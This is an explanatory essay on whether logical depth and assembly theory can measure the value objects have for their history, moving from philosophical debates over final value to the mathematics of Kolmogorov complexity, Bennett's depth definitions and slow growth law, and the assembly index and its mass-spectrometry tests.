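# Logical depth and assembly measures as stand-ins for the value of history

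## What does it mean to value something for its history?

People often value an object for where it came from as well as for what it is like now. Collectors pay for an author's manuscript, and families keep a grandparent's watch that no longer runs. Since the 1980s, scientists have proposed several measures, calculable in principle from the object itself, that reflect how much had to happen before such an object could exist. The best known are logical depth, from the physicist Charles Bennett, and the assembly index, from the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker. Some writers have suggested that such a measure could serve as a standard of value. Whether that is possible depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what it means to value something for its past.

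Suppose an author writes a novel by hand, and a machine then builds a second manuscript that matches the first down to the last fibre and trace of ink. The second manuscript is a duplicate, meaning that it shares every present physical feature with the first but has a different origin, so a scholar can study the same crossings-out in either. The two differ only in provenance, the actual chain of events that links an object to its origin. Both chains lead back to the author, but the duplicate's chain passes through the machine. Many people would still want the manuscript that the author touched, even if they were convinced that no test could tell the two apart.

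### Value for its own sake and value in itself

Instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means to something else, cannot explain this preference. A manuscript is a means to scholarship and to money, but the duplicate serves scholarship equally well, and the original sells for more only because buyers already prefer originals.

The other traditional option is intrinsic value, the value a thing has in virtue of its internal properties. The philosopher G. E. Moore held that anything exactly like a given object must have the same degree of intrinsic value. The two manuscripts are exactly alike, so their intrinsic value must be equal. If intrinsic value were the only value a thing could have for its own sake, as philosophers long assumed, a person who preferred the original would either be making a mistake or have some further use in mind. Zimmerman and Bradley (2025), in *Intrinsic vs.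 Extrinsic Value*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, still introduce intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as though the phrases were interchangeable.

Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, distinguishes instrumental goods, which are valued as means, from final goods, which are valued as ends. She separately distinguishes things that have their goodness in themselves from things that get it from elsewhere. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, and this definition does not require that value to rest on the thing's inner properties. Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they do not want it merely as a means. Yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold.

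*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) points out an ambiguity in Korsgaard's talk of the "source" of a thing's value. The word can mean the features for which people value the thing, or whatever makes those features count. The paper compares a legal move in chess, which is legal because of where the pieces stand, although human convention made the rules. Similarly, someone who believes that all value comes from human desire can still hold that a sunset is valuable purely for how it looks. Its value would then be intrinsic, even though desire conferred it. To show that final value can be extrinsic, one needs a case in which the valued feature lies outside the object. The manuscript is such a case, because people want it for having been written by its author, which is a relation between some paper and a person who may be long dead.

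Later writers most often cite Shelly Kagan's example, from *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has already served as a means to a great good, but Kagan suggests that its continued existence also has value as an end, so the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. Without its history, the pen would probably have no such value. That history can be traced. A Christie's auction house census lists three known pens that Lincoln used on emancipation measures, and identifies each by the document Lincoln signed with it and the date, from April 1862 to January 1863.

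Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the examples of Princess Diana's dress, Napoleon's hat, and an original work of art rather than a copy. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. They reply that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without making the dress a means of satisfying that wish. A wilderness untouched by humans is a clearer example, because people can value it while knowing that they will never visit.

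Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that such examples show any final value. He argues that if Lincoln's pen has final value, it does so because it was instrumentally valuable, and it was instrumentally valuable because something else was good. Since "because" is transitive, the pen's value derives from the value of something else, and on the standard accounts final value cannot be derivative in this way. Tucker concludes that the pen has sentimental value, a capacity to stir feelings that varies from person to person, and that it simply stirs a great many people.

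A blog post in reply, *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), accepts this explanation of the pen's value but denies that it settles anything. It argues that what matters is the kind of care the pen warrants. Someone who hopes an x-ray will show no broken bone would be content with any equally informative image, whereas someone who values Lincoln's pen would not accept another pen in its place. This test of replaceability fits the manuscripts well, because the duplicate is as informative as the original, yet people who want the original turn it down.

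The test does not fully answer Tucker, however. It shows how people value the original, and he is right that being valued is not the same as being valuable. He also concedes that his argument may not apply to the untouched forest, whose value does not obviously derive from the value of anything else. The case for final value based on history therefore looks good but not conclusive. If Tucker is right about the other cases, a manuscript's worth varies with the feelings of whoever holds it, and no single number could give its worth for everyone.

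Philosophers also dispute what bears the value. A critic may say that only the state of affairs in which a dress with this past exists is valuable, not the dress itself, and that the past is then an internal feature of that state. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this reverses the explanation, because if the existence of the wilderness is good, that is because the wilderness is good. In *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, Timothy Perrine (2023) instead treats states of affairs as the primary bearers of value. On either view, the past is part of what people value, so a measurement of the object's present condition could leave something out.

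"Terminal value" is more useful as a term for what an agent prefers than as a synonym for final value, though some writers use it that way, as the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* (2022) does. A terminal value is something the agent prefers for its own sake and not as a means, whether or not the thing deserves it.

### Why anyone would want a stand-in

A proxy, or formal stand-in, is a quantity that people measure in place of the thing they care about, because the two usually go together. For example, geologists estimate how long ago a rock solidified from the ratios of its isotopes. These ratios are useful because radioactive decay ties them to the rock's age, but they don't measure how much has happened to it. Bennett observes in *Complexity in the Universe* that a rock can be very old and have had a rather uneventful past.

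A proxy for history is most clearly attractive when people have to compare unlike things. An expert can rank one manuscript against another, but a fund that must choose between a manuscript and a stand of ancient trees has no common scale. A number that applied to both would provide one, if it measured the right thing. An agent that doesn't share human sentiments, such as an artificial system or a visitor from another planet, might also be able to use it. In a 2013 talk, *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett asked whether the theory of computation could yield a "non-anthropocentric criterion" of what civilization ought to foster and preserve.

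Judgments of historical value are also biased toward fame. Diana's dress and Napoleon's hat owe much of their standing to it, while an object with an equally eventful past among forgotten people has no one to argue for its value. A number computed from the object would not depend on fame, but it could also leave out the reason people value the object. Someone who values Lincoln's pen, for example, values it because he signed the Emancipation Proclamation with it.

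Wiesner and Ladyman (2020) argue in *Measuring complexity* that every measure of complexity captures only some aspect of it. They describe logical depth and several other measures from the same period as thought experiments that nobody can apply to real systems in practice. That is a serious limit for a heritage fund, but it matters less to a philosopher who wants to know whether the idea of an amount of history makes sense.

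### Strings, programs and Kolmogorov complexity

To compute anything about a manuscript, someone must first turn it into digits. For Bennett, a digital object is anything that a finite string of zeros and ones can represent, such as a genome or a physical state recorded at a chosen resolution. A page scanned as a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, each black or white, becomes a string of one million bits. A finer scan gives a longer string, and the person scanning chooses the resolution. At any given resolution, the original manuscript and its duplicate give the same string.

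A universal computer can reproduce the behaviour of any other computer, given a suitable program. Ordinary computers are universal except that their memory is limited. With such a machine, the vague question of how an object might have come about becomes the exact question of which programs output a given string. Bennett develops this analogy in a later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), where he likens the programs that output a string to rival explanations of a phenomenon, and a needlessly long program to a theory with ad hoc assumptions. The analogy depends on his stated presumption that universal computers can simulate every process of physical causation.

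The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer and then halts. For a string x, a computer U and programs p of length |p|,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently between 1964 and 1966. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness. The definition suits a particular manuscript because it applies to a single string, without specifying a population the string came from.

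The choice of computer has a limited effect on a string's complexity. A program written for machine V can run on machine U if it is preceded by a translator, a fixed piece of code that makes U imitate V. Any string's complexity on U therefore exceeds its complexity on V by at most the length of that translator, and the same holds in reverse. If the translators are a few thousand bits long, the difference is small for a random string of a million bits, but it can dominate the complexity of a twenty-bit string.

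A one-line program can print a string of a million zeros. A short program can also compute the first million binary digits of pi, even though they look patternless. But for a record of a million fair coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, so the string's complexity is close to a million bits.

Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^n strings of length n but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. With k at 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand. Scott Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* includes the claim that the overwhelming majority of strings are patternless among the intuitions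 that the definition turns into theorems. It also notes the drawback that no algorithm computes K for every string. Any program found for a string gives an upper limit on its complexity, but in general nobody can be sure that a shorter one does not exist.

Kolmogorov complexity gives the wrong ranking when used to measure what people treasure. A scanned page of a novel contains repeated letter shapes, blank margins and predictable words, so a good program can compress it. A page of television static at the same resolution hardly compresses, so it scores higher. The static contains as much information as a page of its size can hold, but it is of almost no interest because its bits record only how each dot happened to fall. In *Measuring Complexity*, Nick Szabo (1994) makes the same comparison between a hot gas and the DNA of a California condor, both of which take many bits to describe.

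Bennett argues that information content measures randomness rather than organization. In a genome, it reflects the parts that evolution could just as well have settled differently. Preferring low information content doesn't help either, since a blank page scores lowest. Bennett instead proposes logical depth, which measures how long a string's shortest programs take to run, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures only their length.

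Any number offered as a stand-in for history, including depth, might fail to track it. The sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but, as Bennett remarks in the 2012 essay, its turbulence probably erases the locations of past sunspots fairly quickly. An object can therefore have an eventful past and retain almost no measurable trace of it. The two manuscripts present the opposite difficulty, because their pasts differ even though the evidence is identical.

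The value of an object's history may not depend on how much history it has. A clerk's pen that copied letters for forty years did far more writing than the pen Lincoln used for a signature that took a few seconds, but no museum would trade Lincoln's pen for the clerk's. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, drawing on Marcia Baron, point out that different values call for different responses. Some call for producing as much of a thing as possible, while an untouched wilderness calls for protection and Diana's dress for cherishing. If history also calls for protecting or cherishing, a person could care about it deeply and have no reason to want more of it.

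## How does logical depth measure the computation behind an object?

Bennett's argument for logical depth starts from Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the explanation with the fewest assumptions. His lecture slides, *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend* (2018), apply the rule even when it takes a long, complicated deduction to get from the simple hypothesis to the facts. If programs are explanations, the shortest program for a string is its most plausible explanation, and that program's running time is the number of steps in the string's most plausible history.

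In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Bennett tried three definitions of logical depth before settling on a fourth. Vereshchagin and Shen quote all four in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) and explain how they are related.

### From the shortest program to the final definition

The simplest definition of a string's depth is the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. This definition is weak because the result can depend on a single bit of program length. Suppose the shortest program for a string runs for a billion years, and a program one bit longer outputs the same string in a second. The string then counts as a billion years deep, although the one-bit difference is no better evidence of a long history than a single coin toss. On a slightly different computer, the fast program might be the shorter one, and the string's depth would drop to a second.

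Bennett's first repair was to consider every program that is nearly as short as the shortest. The depth of x at significance level s is then the shortest running time among programs at most s bits longer than the minimum:

depth_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

where T(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. The significance level s is the number of bits of unneeded assumption that a faster explanation must contain before anyone sets it aside.

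Consider a string of a million bits, and assume that only three of the programs that output it matter.

| Program | Length in bits | Running time in steps | Bits above the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 400 | 10^15 | 0 |
| Longer but faster | 450 | 10^9 | 50 |
| Verbatim print program | 1,000,100 | 10^6 | 999,700 |

At s = 20, only the shortest program counts, so the string's depth is 10^15 steps, or about twelve days on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. At s = 100, the 450-bit program counts too, and the depth falls to 10^9 steps, or one second. At s = 10^6, the print program also counts, and the depth is 10^6 steps, or a thousandth of a second.

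A higher significance level s is a stricter standard of evidence for rejecting a history. Someone who guesses at random has about one chance in a million of getting 20 bits right, and about one in 10^30 of getting 100 right. At s = 20, we reject the one-second history because it needs 50 bits of luck, and conclude that the string took twelve days. At s = 100, 50 bits are too few to reject it. The string's depth therefore depends on s, and falls in steps as s rises.

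This definition still ignores how many programs there are of each length. Suppose that 2^50 different programs of 450 bits all output the string in a second. A monkey typing zeros and ones at random, which is Bennett's usual illustration, is as likely to type one of them as to type the 400-bit program. Taken together, the fast explanations are just as plausible as the slow one, yet at s = 20 the definition excludes them all. Bennett therefore replaced program length with algorithmic probability, the chance that the monkey's typing would make the computer output x and halt:

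P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p with U(p) = x.

The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to at most one. Let P_t(x) be the same sum over only those programs that halt within t steps. The depth of x at level s is the smallest t at which P_t(x) reaches 2^(−s) P(x). Bennett compares this to an ordinary statistical test. The null hypothesis is that x arose in fewer than t steps, and one rejects it when it is less likely than tossing s tails in a row. At s = 20, the example string is still twelve days deep if it has a single fast program, but only one second deep if it has 2^50 of them. Bennett thought it possible, though unproven, that some objects have many fast programs and no short one.

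His final definition goes back to single programs, but asks how far each program could itself be compressed:

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − K(p) < s }.

For a program p, K(p) is the length of the shortest program that outputs p. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program p that outputs it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than K(p). Bennett preferred this version because it appeared to give a stronger slow growth law, his theorem about how quickly depth can increase.

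The final definition agrees closely with the one based on algorithmic probability. If only one 450-bit program outputs the example string within a second, we can describe that program more briefly by running the 400-bit program and then searching for the 450-bit program that gives the same output within a second. This saves about 50 bits, ignoring the overhead of the search, so the fast program is compressible and does not count at s = 20. If there are 2^50 such programs, picking one out takes another 50 bits, so most of them are incompressible and the string is only one second deep. According to Vereshchagin and Shen, switching between the two definitions leaves the time unchanged and shifts s by at most a logarithmic amount.

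Even under the final definition, a small change in the significance level s can change the depth enormously. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, found a sequence of ever longer strings for which one extra bit of significance lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. At s = 0, the depth of such a string of length n is incomputably large, while at some level not much above n, the print program lowers it to roughly n log n steps. This drop occurs over about n one-bit increases in s, so at least one of them must lower the depth by an incomputably large amount. These strings are specially chosen, and the theorem does not show that a scanned manuscript would behave this way. Still, it means that a depth figure is hard to interpret without its significance level and, preferably, the depths at the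 levels on either side.

There is also some evidence that the curve as a whole captures something real. Vereshchagin and Shen describe a proof that it matches, to within logarithmic terms, a curve that shows how well simple statistical models can fit the string. That second curve arises separately, from Kolmogorov's work on statistics. They take this match as a sign that the curve is nearly as fundamental as Kolmogorov complexity. However, the match holds only on a time scale too coarse to distinguish a second from the age of the universe.

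### Zeros, coin tosses and the digits of π

A million zeros are shallow because a one-line program produces them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow. They hardly compress, so a program that simply prints them is close enough to the shortest program to count at all but the lowest significance levels, and it runs quickly. Bennett's lecture slides add another shallow example, strings in which zeros alternate with random bits, since a program can store the random bits and insert the zeros.

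The shortest program for a string is shallow. It has no much shorter description, because that description would give a shorter program for the string, so it looks like a random string. Compressing a deep file as far as possible therefore produces a shallow one, and recovering the original takes at least as many steps as the original's depth.

The digits of π are the usual example of a deep string. In 1988, Bennett listed them among objects that contain evidence of a nontrivial causal history. He is more careful in *Complexity in the Universe*, where he says that nobody has proved the second million digits deep. A small program can output those digits by computing π and discarding the first million.

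The first million digits of π are a poor example of depth because an ordinary laptop computes them in about a second. The fast program may be a few thousand bits longer than the simplest one, so the digits could have a depth greater than a second only at low significance levels. Bennett calls an infinite sequence strongly deep if, for every computable time limit, all but finitely many of its opening segments have a depth beyond the limit. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) recalls his proof that no computable sequence is strongly deep, which rules out the infinite expansion of π. Bennett's example of a strongly deep sequence is the halting set, the list of which programs eventually stop.

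### Strings that are provably deep

Bennett uses a diagonal argument to show that deep finite strings exist. Such an argument defines an object by making it differ from everything on a list. For a chosen length N, his algorithm simulates every computation that runs for fewer than 2^N steps. For each N-bit string, it adds up the probability that the string receives from these computations alone. It then prints the first string, in dictionary order, whose total is below 2^(−N/2).

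Such a string must exist because, if fast computations gave each of the 2^N strings of length N a probability of at least 2^(−N/2), the total would be at least 2^(N/2), which exceeds one. The string also has a short description, because the algorithm outputs it. If the algorithm takes c bits to write down and N takes about log N more bits to specify, the string's full algorithmic probability is at least about 2^(−c − log N). Fast computations therefore supply at most a fraction 2^(−(N/2 − log N − c)) of that probability, so the string is 2^N steps deep at a significance level of about N/2 − log N − c bits.

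With N = 10,000 and an assumed c of 3,000 bits, the string is 2^10,000 steps deep at a significance level of almost 2,000 bits. For a string of only a few hundred bits, c would exceed the margin, and the argument would prove nothing about the string's depth.

A more general version of the algorithm takes both a length n and a running time T. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) describes its output as an n-bit string of depth T at a significance level of about n − K(T), less a logarithmic term. The level depends on how hard T is to describe, and hardly at all on how large T is. The number 10^(10^100) has a very short description, so some string of ten thousand bits is that many steps deep with thousands of bits of significance. Depth therefore has no natural upper limit for an object of a given size. In *What increases when a self-organizing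 system organizes itself?*, Bennett compares such an object to a microscopic fossil, which can be evidence of an arbitrarily long evolution.

### Depth in physical systems

The diagonal algorithm needs memory exponential in N and even more time, so it does not show that deep objects can arise in nature. Bennett estimates that a physical system with N degrees of freedom, or roughly N independent parts, can go through at most about 2^N steps before it starts to repeat itself. The deepest state it could reach would take 2^N steps to compute from a concise description, but only N bits of memory. A system left at equilibrium for that long usually becomes shallow again, because the evidence of its history has faded.

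Whether any system can become that deep depends on whether the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input size N, such as N² or N³. PSPACE contains the problems that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is larger. If the two classes were equal, every exponentially long computation in a small memory would have a shortcut, and no physical system could be more than polynomially deep.

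Whether P equals PSPACE is still an open question. Nobody appears to have proved that they differ, and a proof that they are equal would also prove that P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, because NP lies between P and PSPACE. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, several of them in theoretical computer science, but Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

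Nobody can prove that a particular physical system's depth is more than polynomial in the memory it uses. Bennett gets around this by assuming that cryptographically strong pseudorandom generators exist. These programs stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If they exist, systems with limited memory can produce exponentially deep outputs. Most of modern cryptography rests on similar assumptions, but this one is stronger than the claim that P and PSPACE differ, so it could be false even if that claim is true. Experts' expectations about computational hardness have failed recently. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) refers to an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain search problems must take.

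Even if P equals PSPACE, physical objects such as manuscripts and forests could still differ greatly in logical depth, because a polynomial in the number of atoms in a forest is already an enormous number.

### The slow growth law

Bennett argues that any reasonable measure of organization should increase only slowly. In his example, a flask of sterile nutrient soon fills with bacteria after a single bacterium is added. Without that bacterium, the same change would still be consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, but nobody expects it. He needed a different principle to rule it out, and he proved one for logical depth.

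The slow growth law is the theorem that a fast process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, except with low probability. To state it exactly, let q be a program whose bits come from coin tosses, let q(x) be its output when it receives x as input, and choose two significance levels with s₂ greater than s₁. Then

Pr [ D_s₂(q(x)) > D_s₁(x) + T(q) + c₁ ] < 2^(−(s₂ − s₁) + c₂),

where T(q) is the time that q takes on x, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend only on the computer. In words, the output is unlikely to be deeper than the depth of the input plus the time the process took. If s₂ exceeds s₁ by 40 bits more than c₂, the chance of an exception is less than one in a trillion.

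The proof uses the final definition of depth. Let p be the fastest program that outputs x and cannot be shortened by s₁ bits or more. Running p and then q produces the new string in about D_s₁(x) + T(q) steps. Suppose the new string is deeper than this at level s₂. Then, by definition, every program that outputs it this quickly, including p followed by q, must be compressible by at least s₂ bits. Fewer than s₁ of those bits can come from compressing p alone, so at least s₂ − s₁ must come from regularities in q or similarities between q and p. Since q consists of coin tosses, the counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible applies to it, and the chance of saving k bits this way is at most about 2^(−k).

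Exceptions occur because the coin tosses could happen to spell out a deep string. Someone could also write a program that already contains one, so the law restricts a deterministic process only when the process's own description is short. A photocopier can output a deep page only if it receives one or already has one stored inside it.

The slow growth law also implies that two shallow strings can form a deep pair. Let x be a deep string and r a string of coin tosses of the same length, and make y by flipping each bit of r wherever x has a one. On its own, y is as random as r, so both are shallow. But anyone who has both r and y can recover x almost immediately, so the pair must be deep. This is consistent with the law because making y required x. A collector who measured the depth of r and y separately would rate each worthless as a record of the past.

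Bienvenu and Porter give a short new proof of the law for infinite sequences. They take the ratio of the algorithmic probability of each opening segment of a sequence to the probability that a computable forecast gives it. A sequence is strongly deep if this ratio grows without limit for every computable forecast. Any forecast of a process's inputs gives a forecast of its outputs, by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that lead to each output. Under these two forecasts, the ratio for the output is at most a constant times the ratio for the input, so the output cannot be strongly deep unless the input was. They also prove that a program supplied with coin tosses has zero probability of producing a strongly deep sequence, however long it runs. For any one fixed time limit, though, the probability of producing depth beyond that limit is greater than zero. A long random process can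 therefore produce a great deal of depth, which is roughly what Bennett needs for biological evolution.

### The choice of computer

The choice of computer affects depth more than it affects Kolmogorov complexity, because one machine may take much longer than another to do the same work. Bennett gives the example of a second machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to simulate t steps of the first. An object 10^9 steps deep on the first machine could be about 10^18 steps deep on the second, while an object 10^15 steps deep might hardly change if the second machine happened to suit its program. This would reverse their ranking. Rankings are reliable only where the gap in depth is larger than such a polynomial difference.

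Restricting the choice of machine helps. Antunes and colleagues fix a reference machine with two work tapes, which can reproduce n steps of a machine with any larger fixed number of tapes in about n log n steps. The strings must also be long enough, and Bennett puts the minimum at a few thousand bits, the typical length of a program that translates between two simple computers. A scanned page is easily longer than this, but a signature described in a few words is too short.

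Logical depth also depends on how many operations the machine can perform at once. On a serial machine, which performs one at a time, simulating a thousand trees growing side by side can take a thousand times as many steps as simulating one, while on a parallel machine it may take no longer. Depth therefore reflects total work on a serial machine and elapsed time on a parallel one, and either could reasonably be what someone means by the amount of history in a forest.

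After Bennett presented these ideas at a conference, the physicist Andreas Albrecht asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. On that machine, the genome would be shallow. Bennett replied that nobody could fairly call a computer with a built-in genome simple. His answer is sensible, but it means depth relies on a prior judgment about which machines are simple.

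### Proving that something is deep or shallow

No algorithm computes depth for every string. With enough effort, one can prove that a deep string is deep, but there is no general way to prove that a string is shallow.

The million-bit example shows why. To prove that the string is at least 10^15 steps deep at s = 20, using the definition based on program length, someone would have to run every program of up to 420 bits for just under 10^15 steps. If none of them outputs the string in that time, any program that produces it in fewer than 10^15 steps must be longer than 420 bits. Since the shortest program for the string is no longer than the 400-bit one, any such faster program is more than 20 bits longer than the shortest. The proof is finite, but it requires running more than 10^126 programs.

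To prove instead that the string is no more than 10^9 steps deep at s = 100, someone would have to show that the 450-bit program is within 100 bits of the shortest, which means that no program under 350 bits outputs the string. Some 200-bit program might still be running after 10^40 steps, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether it will ever stop. If it did stop and output the string, the 400-bit and 450-bit programs would both be too long to count at s = 100, and the depth would be more than 10^40 steps.

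Bennett accepts this as a normal feature of science, in which some phenomena always look more random and less deep than they are. It is a bigger problem for a practical assessor, because nobody can carry out the exhaustive search. Any depth figure for a real manuscript would be an estimate that a newly discovered program could raise or lower.

If we know what process made an object, and a computer can simulate that process in t steps, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the object is much deeper than t. This is enough for Bennett, who wants to study what physical processes can produce. It does little to help someone who has found an object and wants to learn its history, because the argument requires already knowing that history.

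Weaker measures avoid part of the problem. *Feasible Depth* replaces the universal computer with more limited ones, such as machines with a fixed, finite number of internal states. Constant and random sequences are still shallow by these measures, and a version of the slow growth law still holds. However, these measures cannot detect most of the regularities that a universal computer can, so they provide less information about an object's possible history.

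### Copies, padding and samples

Copying an object barely changes its depth. A program that outputs the example string a thousand times needs only a short extra loop and about 10^9 more steps, very few compared with 10^15. A fast program can also extract one copy from the thousand, so by the slow growth law one copy cannot be much deeper than all of them together. Similarly, the first bacterium in Bennett's flask adds a great deal of depth, but its billions of descendants add almost none.

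Padding a string with zeros barely changes its logical depth, for similar reasons. Random padding adds a lot of information, but it lengthens the slow and fast programs equally, so the gaps between them stay the same. Vereshchagin and Shen prove a version of this result on their coarse time scale.

Noise has a larger effect. If one in every hundred bits of the example string flips at random, the slow program needs about 81,000 extra bits to record the errors. The print program stays the same length because it can print the altered string just as easily, so its excess over the shortest program falls from 999,700 bits to about 919,000. The evidence against simple printing is therefore weaker, but the string is still deep at moderate significance levels until enough noise is added to remove its depth.

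If a deterministic pseudorandom program had produced every accident in the Earth's past, living things would contain very little information, because a short program could generate them all. Bennett expects that they would still be about as deep as they are now.

A small sample can be as deep as the whole if it preserves the evidence. Bennett's example is a single DNA molecule, which contains signs of the long evolution behind it. Some samples don't preserve the evidence. Either of the strings r and y, for example, reveals nothing about x on its own. Ordinary objects that do preserve it are deep. At the same conference, Bennett showed a pull-tab from a beer can that he had found on the ground outside the hotel. He called it trivial and worthless, but argued that it was so implausible without biological evolution that it probably made the ground beneath it nearly as deep as the civilization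 that brewed the beer.

Someone then asked Bennett how the pull-tab compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada. He answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". Both contain evidence of the same biological and cultural evolution, and the palace adds only what a civilization that makes beer cans would probably not have produced anyway.

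## What does assembly theory measure, and how does it differ from depth?

Assembly theory, which Cronin, Walker and their colleagues have been developing since 2014, is mainly meant to detect life, including unfamiliar life on other planets, from the things that life produces. It uses both the number of steps needed to build an object and the number of copies as evidence of where the object came from. By contrast, copying an object adds almost nothing to its logical depth.

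Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, define the assembly index as the fewest joining steps that build an object from basic parts, when the builder can reuse every part already made. Take the word BANANA. The basic parts are the letters A, B and N, and each step joins two available pieces end to end:

1. B + A = BA
2. N + A = NA
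3. BA + NA = BANA
4. BANA + NA = BANANA

Building BANANA one letter at a time would take five joins, and using NA twice saves one. No route takes fewer than four. Two joins can produce at most four letters, so the last five letters, ANANA, need at least three joins, and attaching the B, which occurs only once, takes another. The index of BANANA is therefore 4.

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and a join merges two fragments at a shared atom.

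### Copy number and assembly

A single complicated molecule could result from a series of lucky accidents. Thousands of identical ones are much harder to explain without some process that makes them repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues therefore combine the index with the copy number, which is how many indistinguishable copies of an object are present in a sample. For a whole collection of objects, they define a quantity called assembly:

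A = Σ e^(a_i) × (n_i − 1) / N_T

Here a_i is the assembly index of the i-th type of object, n_i is its copy number, N_T is the total number of objects, and the sum runs over all types.

Suppose a tray holds four wooden signs, three that read BANANA and one that reads ORANGE. BANANA has an assembly index of 4, and e^4 is about 54.6, so the three BANANA signs contribute 54.6 × 2 / 4, or about 27, to A. The ORANGE sign contributes nothing, because n_i − 1 is zero. The same is true of any object that exists only once, however high its index, so a unique manuscript adds nothing to A unless a perfect duplicate is made.

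The exponential gives complicated objects a very large weight. Each extra step multiplies an object's contribution by about 2.7, so ten extra steps multiply it by about 22,000.

Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, give a revised equation:

A = Ω × (1/N_T) × Σ n_i e^(a_i), summed only over types with n_i > 1

Ω is a constant, with units of energy per mole when the objects are molecules. A lone object still contributes nothing, but once a second copy exists, the first copy counts too. With Ω set to 1, the tray's assembly rises from about 27 to about 41. The change doubles the contribution of an object with two copies and makes almost no difference to an object with thousands.

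Cronin and Walker also offer a new argument for the exponential. They imagine that "virtual copies" of an object build up at a rate of 1/P over a × P moments in its past, where P is the number of possibilities from which selection picks. The total is (1 + 1/P)^(aP), which approaches e^a as P grows without limit. If P were 1, the weight would be 2^a. The e in the equation therefore depends on the assumption that selection works on a continuum of possibilities, which nobody has checked by measurement.

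Sharma and colleagues interpret A as the total selection needed to produce the collection. By selection they mean any process that favours some objects over others, such as Darwinian evolution. They illustrate this with a simulated pool of chain molecules that grow by joining. In one version, the program joined two chains at random. In the other, it always used the newest chain, and this version reached higher assembly indices while exploring a smaller share of the possible chains. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2024) calls the argument circular, because the simulation assumes the selection it is supposed to reveal. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they put selection into their models by hand. The simulation shows that selection can produce higher assembly indices, but it doesn't rule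 out other causes.

### The mass-spectrometry experiment

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, an earlier laboratory study of whether molecules with a high index come only from living things. They used a tandem mass spectrometer, which picks out molecules of one mass from a mixture, breaks them up and records the masses of the fragments. A molecule with many different parts should give many different fragments, so the number of peaks in the record should rise with the index.

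The team checked this on more than 100 small molecules and peptides whose indices they had calculated and found a correlation of 0.89, so they could estimate an unknown molecule's index by counting its peaks. The method also accounts for copy number, because the instrument detects a molecule only when at least about 10,000 identical copies are present.

The biological samples included *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and the cancer drug Taxol, which comes from yew trees. Other samples came from laboratory reactions without enzymes, such as the Miller–Urey experiment, in which sparks pass through a mixture of simple gases. There were also minerals, coal and burnt yeast. The team analysed a further group without knowing the samples' origins. This group included a piece of the Murchison meteorite, sediment from a bay, and biological material, some about 30,000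 years old and some about 14 million years old.

Only samples from living sources had an estimated assembly index above about 15. Some samples of biological origin, including the bay sediment and some of the whisky, had lower estimates. Marshall and colleagues expected such false negatives because living things also make simple molecules such as carbon dioxide. A high index is therefore meant to be evidence of life, but a low index is not evidence against it.

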